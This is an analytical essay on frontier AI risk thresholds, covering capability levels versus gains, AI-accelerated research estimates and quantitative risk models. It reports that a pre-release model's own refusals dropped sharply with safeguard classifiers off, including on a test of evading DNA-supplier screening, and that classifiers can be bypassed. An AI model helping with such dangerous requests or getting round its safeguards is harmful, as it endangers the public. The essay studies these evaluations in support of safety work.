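Risk can rise even if a new model adds no capability. SecureBio found an example when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct step change in biological capability.

The new model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. On a test of whether an AI agent can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use, the new model scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%, both in versions without biological safeguards. An evaluator who looked only at gains would have found little to report, even though the new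 model still scored far above the expert average on the virology questions.

The important difference was in how often the models refused. To measure the model's own refusals, SecureBio tested versions with the biological classifiers switched off. In the DNA-screening test, these versions of earlier models had refused every request, while an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that such help could still be applied to the dangerous input.

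The public never had access to that version. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals still matter as a second layer.

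We can use the formula from the start to estimate how much risk a lost layer of safeguards can add. Suppose the example figures stay the same, the capability level is 25%, and classifiers deny the model's help to 90% of the people who try. The expected number of harmful events is 0.11 a year if the model's own refusals stop 90% of the rest, and 0.21 if they stop only 2%. Without the model it would be 0.10, so the weaker refusals raise the risk that the model adds about tenfold, from roughly 0.01 to 0.11 events a year.

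Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had found a gap in its safeguard classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Comparing the models' abilities before and after would not have shown the gap.

A developer that repeats its safety tests only when a model becomes more capable can miss problems like these. OpenAI's April 2025 framework partly covers them by requiring a review whenever there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, but someone has to look for that evidence. SecureBio found it for GPT-6.2 Astra within four days of getting access, more than two weeks before the release.

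## What if the threshold is itself defined as an increase?

Most of the thresholds discussed so far concern what someone could do with a model, even where the wording mentions a baseline. But for AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold largely as an increase in how fast the laboratory works, compared with how fast it worked, or would work, without that help. The worry is that faster research could produce every other kind of dangerous ability before anyone has built the safeguards.

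### Twice the pace of progress

Under Anthropic's current policy, either of two findings is enough to cross the threshold. The first is that the company's models have reached a level where they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it interprets as within a factor of five. The second is an increase, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to automated research.

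In February 2026, the policy described that acceleration as fitting two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. On April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress, since twice as many researchers may compete for the same computers or try the same ideas.

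The two readings can differ widely. In the example from the policy's footnote, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so Anthropic gives the result as 81-fold (9 × 9). If AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms and computing power still triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold in a year to reach the same total. That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so in this example AI has to triple the pace of the work it affects to double the overall pace.

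Anthropic changed the definition again on July 8. The pace must now be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas the April version required only that it could happen.

The table uses invented figures to show the effect of the second comparison. In this example, the fastest pace without AI was 10 points a year on a capability index.

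| Pace expected now without AI | Actual pace | Doubled under the April wording? | Doubled under the July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | Yes | Yes |
| 5 points | 10 points | Yes | No |
| 12 points | 21 points | No | No |

The second row is the case that prompted the change. Progress from other sources has slowed and AI makes up the difference, so the total stays the same. Anthropic says this should not count because the trend might continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. That is sensible, but a laboratory in the second row would lose half its progress if it switched off its models, so it would depend heavily on research that people may struggle to check. Another threshold in the policy, for AI systems that could sabotage important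 work, covers part of that problem.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the length of task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight in equal periods. Progress is steady when measured in multiples, but its pace doubles every period when measured in hours. The footnote's example uses multiples, so it would not count this steady growth as a doubling of pace. The definition refers only to "aggregate capabilities", so whoever applies it has to choose an index to measure them.

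### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The baseline therefore includes the AI chatbots and coding tools that researchers already had that year.

An imaginary assistant's help is hard to express as a speedup. If the assistant works about as fast as the researcher, the two can do at most twice the work, and less if the researcher has to explain each job and check the result. As before, twice the work would usually produce less than twice the progress, so OpenAI's High threshold is probably easier to reach than Anthropic's doubling. Reaching it also has milder consequences, since the only specific safeguard OpenAI attaches to it is stronger security. OpenAI intends the threshold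 as an earlier milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on larger investments in safety research and security.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. Like Anthropic's, it can be reached through a level or a gain. The level, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The gain, which it calls a lagging indicator, is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

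"Lagging" is a fair description, because nobody can observe several months of faster progress until those months have passed. At five times the old pace, a three-month wait for confirmation would bring 15 months' worth of progress. The level could give an earlier warning, but evaluators would have to infer that an agent is better than the best human scientists from proxy tests, which have the difficulties described earlier. Even a lower level has been hard to judge. In February 2026, when Anthropic still had a threshold for fully automating entry-level research, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

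### How much can the whole laboratory speed up?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster, cutting it to 8 days. The other 20 days stay the same, perhaps because researchers are waiting for a training run to finish. The whole project now takes 28 days, so it is only about 3.6 times faster.

In general, let f be the share of the original time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f, and the rest takes f / s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

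overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use more processors. As s grows, f / s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − f).

| Share of the original time that AI affects | That work twice as fast | That work ten times as fast | That work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
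| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If AI speeds up only half of a laboratory's work, the laboratory can never go more than twice as fast, and it would reach that limit only if AI did its half instantly. If AI only doubles the speed of the work it affects, it has to affect all of the work for the laboratory's overall pace to double.

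The share f is based on how people spent their time before AI. Someone examining the 100-day project today would find that the work AI speeds up takes 8 of 28 days, or 29%. Putting 29% into the formula would give an overall speed-up of at most 1.4, but the true figure is 3.6.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory still does the same work in the same order. But researchers might run more experiments because code takes less time to write, or AI might find a way to shorten the training runs that delay their work. If the share of work that AI does not speed up falls from 20% to 10%, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 5 to 10. For a developer near the limit, AI that removes a bottleneck can therefore matter more than AI that writes code even faster.

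### Why "leads 26%" doesn't mean twice as fast

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Both can be true, because the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how fast the models improve.

The 26% comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, Claude does large portions of the task under close direction. Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

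*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

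None of these steps measures time. Claude can lead a task that still takes as long as it did before, or one that nobody would have bothered to do without it. The index also has its own threshold, AL4. If many tasks were just short of it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it by August, and the share would have jumped even though the work had changed only slightly.

If we assume that the index's shares reflect how people used to spend their time, we can still use the formula to see which speed-ups are consistent with it. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads is done ten times as fast, 10% is unaffected and the remaining 64% is a collaboration. If collaboration makes that work 1.2 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.5. If it makes the work twice as fast, the overall speed-up is 2.2. The index is therefore consistent with speed-ups both well below and above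 a doubling, and the overall figure depends mostly on the work that Claude doesn't lead.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card's own estimate was a speed-up of 1.5 or more, which is closer to the first result.

Anthropic made both findings itself, and Claude did much of the rating for one of them. The company may also have conflicting incentives. A high degree of automation could impress investors, while a doubling of progress would cross a threshold in the company's policy.

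### Activity grows faster than output

Studies of software developers elsewhere also suggest that activity can increase much more than results do. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a piece of software). But pull requests vary in size and usefulness, and a colleague usually still has to review each one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of software releases, a measure closer to the end of the process, rose by only 30%.

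The formula offers one explanation for the difference. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding was about 36% of the work behind a release and everything else stayed the same, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. The 36% is only an illustration, since 180% is the upper end of the range. Developers might also be writing code that never reaches a release. Anyone who judged progress by the amount of code would have concluded that the pace had nearly tripled.

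AI research could turn activity into output more or less efficiently than ordinary software development does. Much of it is programming, and researchers can often score experiments automatically. But it can also require huge experiments that use scarce computing power, which releasing an app doesn't. The studies are a good reason not to treat Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents working at any one time as a measure of progress, but they can't show how fast the company's models are improving.

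### The laboratory without AI

To measure the gain directly, an evaluator would need to compare two similar laboratories, one with AI and one without. No leading developer now works without AI. A company could ask half its researchers to give up AI for six months, but that would be a large sacrifice. The two halves would also share code, ideas and computers, so the half without AI would still benefit from the other half's work.

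Trials with individual developers are more practical, but even these have become difficult. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The result is out of date because those tools are several generations old, but it still shows that self-reports can be wrong about even the direction of an effect.

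METR said in February 2026 that when it tried to continue this work with newer tools, some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This biases the result, since people are least willing to give up AI where it helps most, and the problem gets harder to avoid as models become more useful. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks three times faster and does nothing for the rest. If developers submit only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, even a perfectly run trial will find no benefit.

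Evaluators can compare a whole laboratory only with its own past. They can compare its current rate of improvement with the rate before AI contributed much, then ask what else has changed. This is easier than finding a control group, but it works only if they can say when AI began to matter and how fast the laboratory would have progressed without it.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR made this kind of comparison over eleven weeks in 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth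 in training compute did not cause the acceleration, most of which it attributes to AI.

If half of the earlier progress came from computing power, as in the policy's example, and that half kept its old pace, the other half must have become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That is a large speedup, but some of Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

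The employees could be right that they work 12 times as fast, even if the company progresses only 1.9 times as fast. By the formula, this would happen if their work accounted for about 52% of the time that progress takes. With the same share, a personal speed-up of 6 gives 1.76 overall, so the second doubling of personal productivity, from 6 to 12, would have added only 0.14. But if bottlenecks in the other 48% were holding the company back, METR should have found signs of them, and it says it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The other explanation is that employees overestimate their own speed, as the developers did in 2025.

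Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though not METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

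Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute because some of the models behind the result are unreleased. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the trend jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise stayed the same. He says adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 (in a Claude Haiku model's system card) to METR's 1.9.

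### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered an earlier date, July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of that date was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the "early warning threshold".

In November, Anthropic said in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that the company has already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

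The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and small changes to the baseline could move it above 2 or further below. If AI had already made research 10% faster in the period before October 2025, progress is now 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. But the July wording also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch before AI mattered. If that stretch was 10% faster than the average METR used, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Both corrections are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

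Cotra's reading is still the more natural one, because the policy applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. It would be odd not to expect one when the central estimate is 1.9, AI's contribution is growing and there is no sign of a significant bottleneck. The policy also requires only that AI research tools plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR attributes more than half of the acceleration to them.

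If METR's estimate is right, another year spent confirming it would bring nearly two more years of progress at the old rate, a drawback that waiting doesn't have with most measurements. Someone could still reasonably argue that Anthropic should wait to see whether the pace lasts, because a year of data covers few models and the index may not reflect everything that matters in research.

Under the policy, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

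## How can both readings be combined in one decision?

A developer may know that its new model gives novices a 22% chance of success, 4 percentage points more than the last model did. It still can't decide whether to release the model from these figures alone, because they measure ability and the decision depends on harm. One proposal is to start from a limit on harm and work back to the level of ability at which harm would exceed it.

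### Two limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely harm of a given severity may become. The limit can apply to the total or to the increase. In the paper's example of the second kind, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Let H be the harm done in a year and s the severity that worries us, such as a thousand deaths. The two limits are then:

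P(H ≥ s, with the model) ≤ R

P(H ≥ s, with the model) − P(H ≥ s, at the baseline) ≤ M

R is the highest acceptable chance of such harm, and M is the largest acceptable increase. Suppose R is 1% a year and M is 0.5 percentage points. A model that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.7% exceeds M but not R, while one that raises it from 0.9% to 1.1% exceeds R but not M.

A developer could estimate both quantities for every model and compare them with R and M. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against relying on this comparison yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds and then base their decisions mainly on capability.

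The formula from the first section combines both readings. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once in ten years and outside defences stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. With an unprotected model, the expected number of harmful events a year is 0.1 × p1 × 0.5, or 0.05 × p1. For numbers this small, that is almost the same as the chance of at least one event. Keeping it at or below 1% requires p1 to be no more than 20%, so the capability threshold belongs there. If p0 is 2%, the baseline risk is 0.1%, and the limit on the increase is stricter, because it requires p1 to be no more than 12%.

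A model above these lines needs safeguards. If the safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting the model's help, even a model with a p1 of 25% leaves the risk at about 0.2%, which is within both limits.

The calculation's weak point is the assumed number of attempts. If there is one a year instead of one a decade, the first threshold falls from 20% to 2%, and the baseline alone uses up the whole limit. The calculation therefore can't set a precise capability threshold. But a developer that publishes it has to say how many attempts it assumed, and other people can then dispute that figure.

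*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives further reasons to set a limit on risk. A limit helps a company spend consistently on different dangers, makes it harder to see a risk estimate first and then call the risk acceptable, and avoids tying the company too early to one safety measure. But developers have an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to weigh possible deaths against benefits and costs. The paper concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

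### Four rules and five releases

A developer that has set a capability threshold can require safeguards when a model's level reaches the threshold, when its gain over the previous model exceeds a limit, when either happens, or only when both do. The table below compares these four rules on an invented sequence of models. The threshold is 20%, the limit on the gain is 6 percentage points, and novices with only a search engine have a 2% chance of success. The last column shows what better testing finds some months after each release.

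| Release | Level in the test | Gain over the previous model | Level found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | +2 points | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | +7 points | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | +7 points | 23% |
| 4 | 22% | +4 points | 24% |
| 5 | 31% | +9 points | 33% |

Releases 3, 4 and 5 are actually above the threshold, so they need stronger safeguards. A rule "stops" a release if it holds the model back until those safeguards are ready.

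| Rule | Releases it stops | Dangerous releases it misses | Releases it stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 20% or more | 4, 5 | 3 | None |
| Gain of 6 points or more | 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Either | 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | 2 |
| Both together | 5 | 3, 4 | None |

If a missed release is twenty times as bad as a needless stop, the total harm from errors is 20 units under the level rule, 21 under the gain rule, 1 under the "either" rule and 40 under the "both together" rule.

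"Either" does best here because the test understated release 3. If that release had really been at 18%, the level rule would have made no mistakes and "either" would have stopped two releases needlessly. With the same costs, the extra stops are worthwhile if more than about one in twenty of them involve a model that is actually above the threshold.

A developer can do better by giving the two measurements different consequences. If a large gain leads to closer testing and only the level leads to safeguards, the developer retests releases 2 and 3 before they go out, which adds two rounds of tests. Provided the closer tests work, it finds that release 2 is at 11% and release 3 at 23%, and it makes no errors.

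"Both together" is the most permissive rule. The clauses about competitors' models come close to it, because they let a developer relax its safeguards when its own model adds little. The argument for the rule is that protecting release 4 achieves little once release 3 is available without protection. But release 3 is unprotected only because the same rule failed to require safeguards for it, so an early mistake becomes the reason for not protecting later models. Like the gain rule, "both together" also permits risk creep.

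### What other industries compare with

A comparison with the existing situation is reassuring only if the existing situation is acceptable. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, discuss an organisation that wants to replace a human reviewer of applications with an AI model. They assume the current process is tolerable, although they admit that such processes have unmeasured biases. That assumption may be fair for a review panel with a long record, but it would be a poor one when the comparison is with an AI model released six months earlier.

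A 2013 EU regulation on rail risk assessment sets out when the assumption is fair. It limits how railways can apply the transport principle mentioned earlier, that a new system must be at least as safe as an existing one. A railway may justify a change by comparing it with a similar system only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still win approval today, and operates in similar conditions.

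Applied to AI, this condition would settle the case of the 25% model whose predecessor scored 24%. If the predecessor was released without safeguards and would not be approved on those terms now, the developer can't use it as the reference, however small the difference between the two models.

A railway that has no suitable reference can follow recognised codes of practice or estimate the risk directly. For technical failures that could lead straight to a catastrophe, the regulation gives a figure of one per billion operating hours. US aviation uses the same figure per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing.

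The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission connects the two kinds of limit even more closely. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to existing reactors and looks at the yearly chance of damage to the core:

- If a change would add more than 1 in 100,000, the Commission normally won't consider it.
- If it would add between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the total has to stay below 1 in 10,000.
- If it would add less than 1 in a million, the operator doesn't need a full calculation of the total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000.

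The permitted increase depends on the existing risk. Operators also have to consider each change in light of earlier ones, which makes it harder to add risk in small steps. AI developers don't have comparable records of failures, so they can't copy the figures, but they could copy the form of the rule, for instance by reducing the gain allowed without review as a model gets closer to the threshold.

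### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, uses both the level and the gain.

A developer judges the model's level using *risk tiers*. For each of the main dangers (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), it has to define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer always has another threshold to watch for. The developer then has to explain why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

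The capability gain affects the decision through a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer of such a model faces lighter requirements and does not need an outside evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference in abilities, design or safeguards that would increase the risk.

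As with railways, only some models can serve as the reference. A reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the EU market before the chapter appeared. The developer must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risk unacceptable. This rule is a better starting point than "no worse than our last model". Its weakest part is the exception for older models, since nobody had to assess them under the Code.

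Quick benchmarks are also a weak test because they can miss a gain that human experts notice, as happened with Claude Mythos 5. The condition about known differences covers such a case only if the developer runs the slower trials before deciding whether to skip them.

### From a test score to expected harm

Touzet and colleagues note that the Code also calls on companies to model the risks. They describe a capability score as one input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

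Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, for attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each multiplies four quantities:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An uplift trial measures only the third factor. If an AI model raised all four factors by half, the trial would show a ratio of 1.5, but the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴).

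The researchers made one set of estimates for a world without significant AI help and another for attackers with unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

These estimates form a Bayesian network. The benchmark result is at the top and affects everything below it, including the chance of success at each stage of an attack. Each stage's chance assumes that the attacker has completed the stage before, so multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws values from that expert's estimates and calculates the loss, which produces a range rather than a single figure.

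Jackson and colleagues describe other evidence that a network could combine, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, records of past attacks and reports on what criminals are doing now. Their example is phishing, where an attacker sends a deceptive email. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked when the emails were researched and written automatically, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

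That is a 4.5-fold gain, but its effect on the number of victims depends on the rest of the network. Suppose email filters stop 90% of both kinds of message. For every hundred emails sent, ordinary phishing then gets 1.2 clicks and the AI version gets 5.4. If the AI version gets past the filters twice as often, it gets 10.8 clicks. If defenders then use AI to catch half of what the filters let through, the figure falls back to 5.4. A test of how persuasive the emails are would give the same result in all three cases.

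These networks are not yet a sound basis for a release decision. The one by Jackson and colleagues is an illustration and does not estimate risk. They say that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, and they have no record of catastrophes to check a network against. Some of the available data comes from security companies, which may overstate a threat because they sell protection against it.

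Murray and colleagues estimated that risk was higher with the best AI systems of 2025 than without AI in seven of nine scenarios. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI, but for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one cybersecurity expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers could compare AI and human estimates on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI's. Multiplying estimates can easily produce such a gap, because four estimates that each differ by a factor of 1.8 in the same direction give results that differ by a factor of 10.5. The human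 estimates were also open to doubt. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the networks are more useful for finding which assumption matters most, and so what to measure next.

### Are the numbers too uncertain?

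A tenfold disagreement is a strong argument against numerical limits on risk. If the limit is 1% and the estimates run from 0.3% to 3%, the choice of expert decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues think absolute thresholds are "rarely workable in practice", so they prefer comparisons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a field without a stable scientific consensus. A developer that wanted to release a model could also assume that there are few attackers, and nobody would have the data to prove that assumption wrong.

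The usual reply is that a verbal verdict depends on the same guesses. An evaluator who calls a risk "low" must have some idea of how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Two evaluators can also agree on "low" while meaning figures on opposite sides of the limit. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree. If they differ only on the number of attackers, they can stop arguing about the model.

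This is a good argument for publishing the numbers, but it doesn't show that a rule should act on them automatically. A middle course is to let a risk estimate decide only when its whole range is on one side of the limit. If the limit is 1%, a range from 0.02% to 0.6% is within it, even if nobody knows where in that range the truth is. A range from 0.2% to 5% includes the limit, so the developer has to rely on the capability threshold and on which mistake would be worse. This approach requires ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, and experts often make theirs too narrow.

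Touzet and colleagues suggest dealing with the incentive to guess low by having developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. That seems much safer than letting a company set the limit, make the estimate and judge the result. It doesn't settle how much risk is tolerable, which Jackson and colleagues rightly call a societal matter and not a statistical one.

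### What a report has to state

Readers can check the level and the gain only if the developer publishes what it used to calculate them. For release 4 in the example, a short table would hold the essential entries. Its dates and group sizes are also invented.

| Entry | Release 4 |
|---|---|
| Participants and conditions | 100 novices in each group, model's safeguards off |
| Baseline and date | Search engine without AI, March 2026 |
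| p0 | 2% |
| p1 | 22%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 31% |
| Gain over the baseline | 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29 |
| Threshold and date | 20%, set in January 2025 |
| Gain over release 3 | 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 15 |
| Cumulative change | From 2% to 22% over four releases |

A developer that reported only the gain over release 3 could truthfully call it insignificant. The full table shows that AI has made novices about eleven times as likely to succeed as they were at the baseline, and that the model is probably above the threshold, though the trial can't confirm this. At the costs assumed above, that is enough reason to require safeguards.
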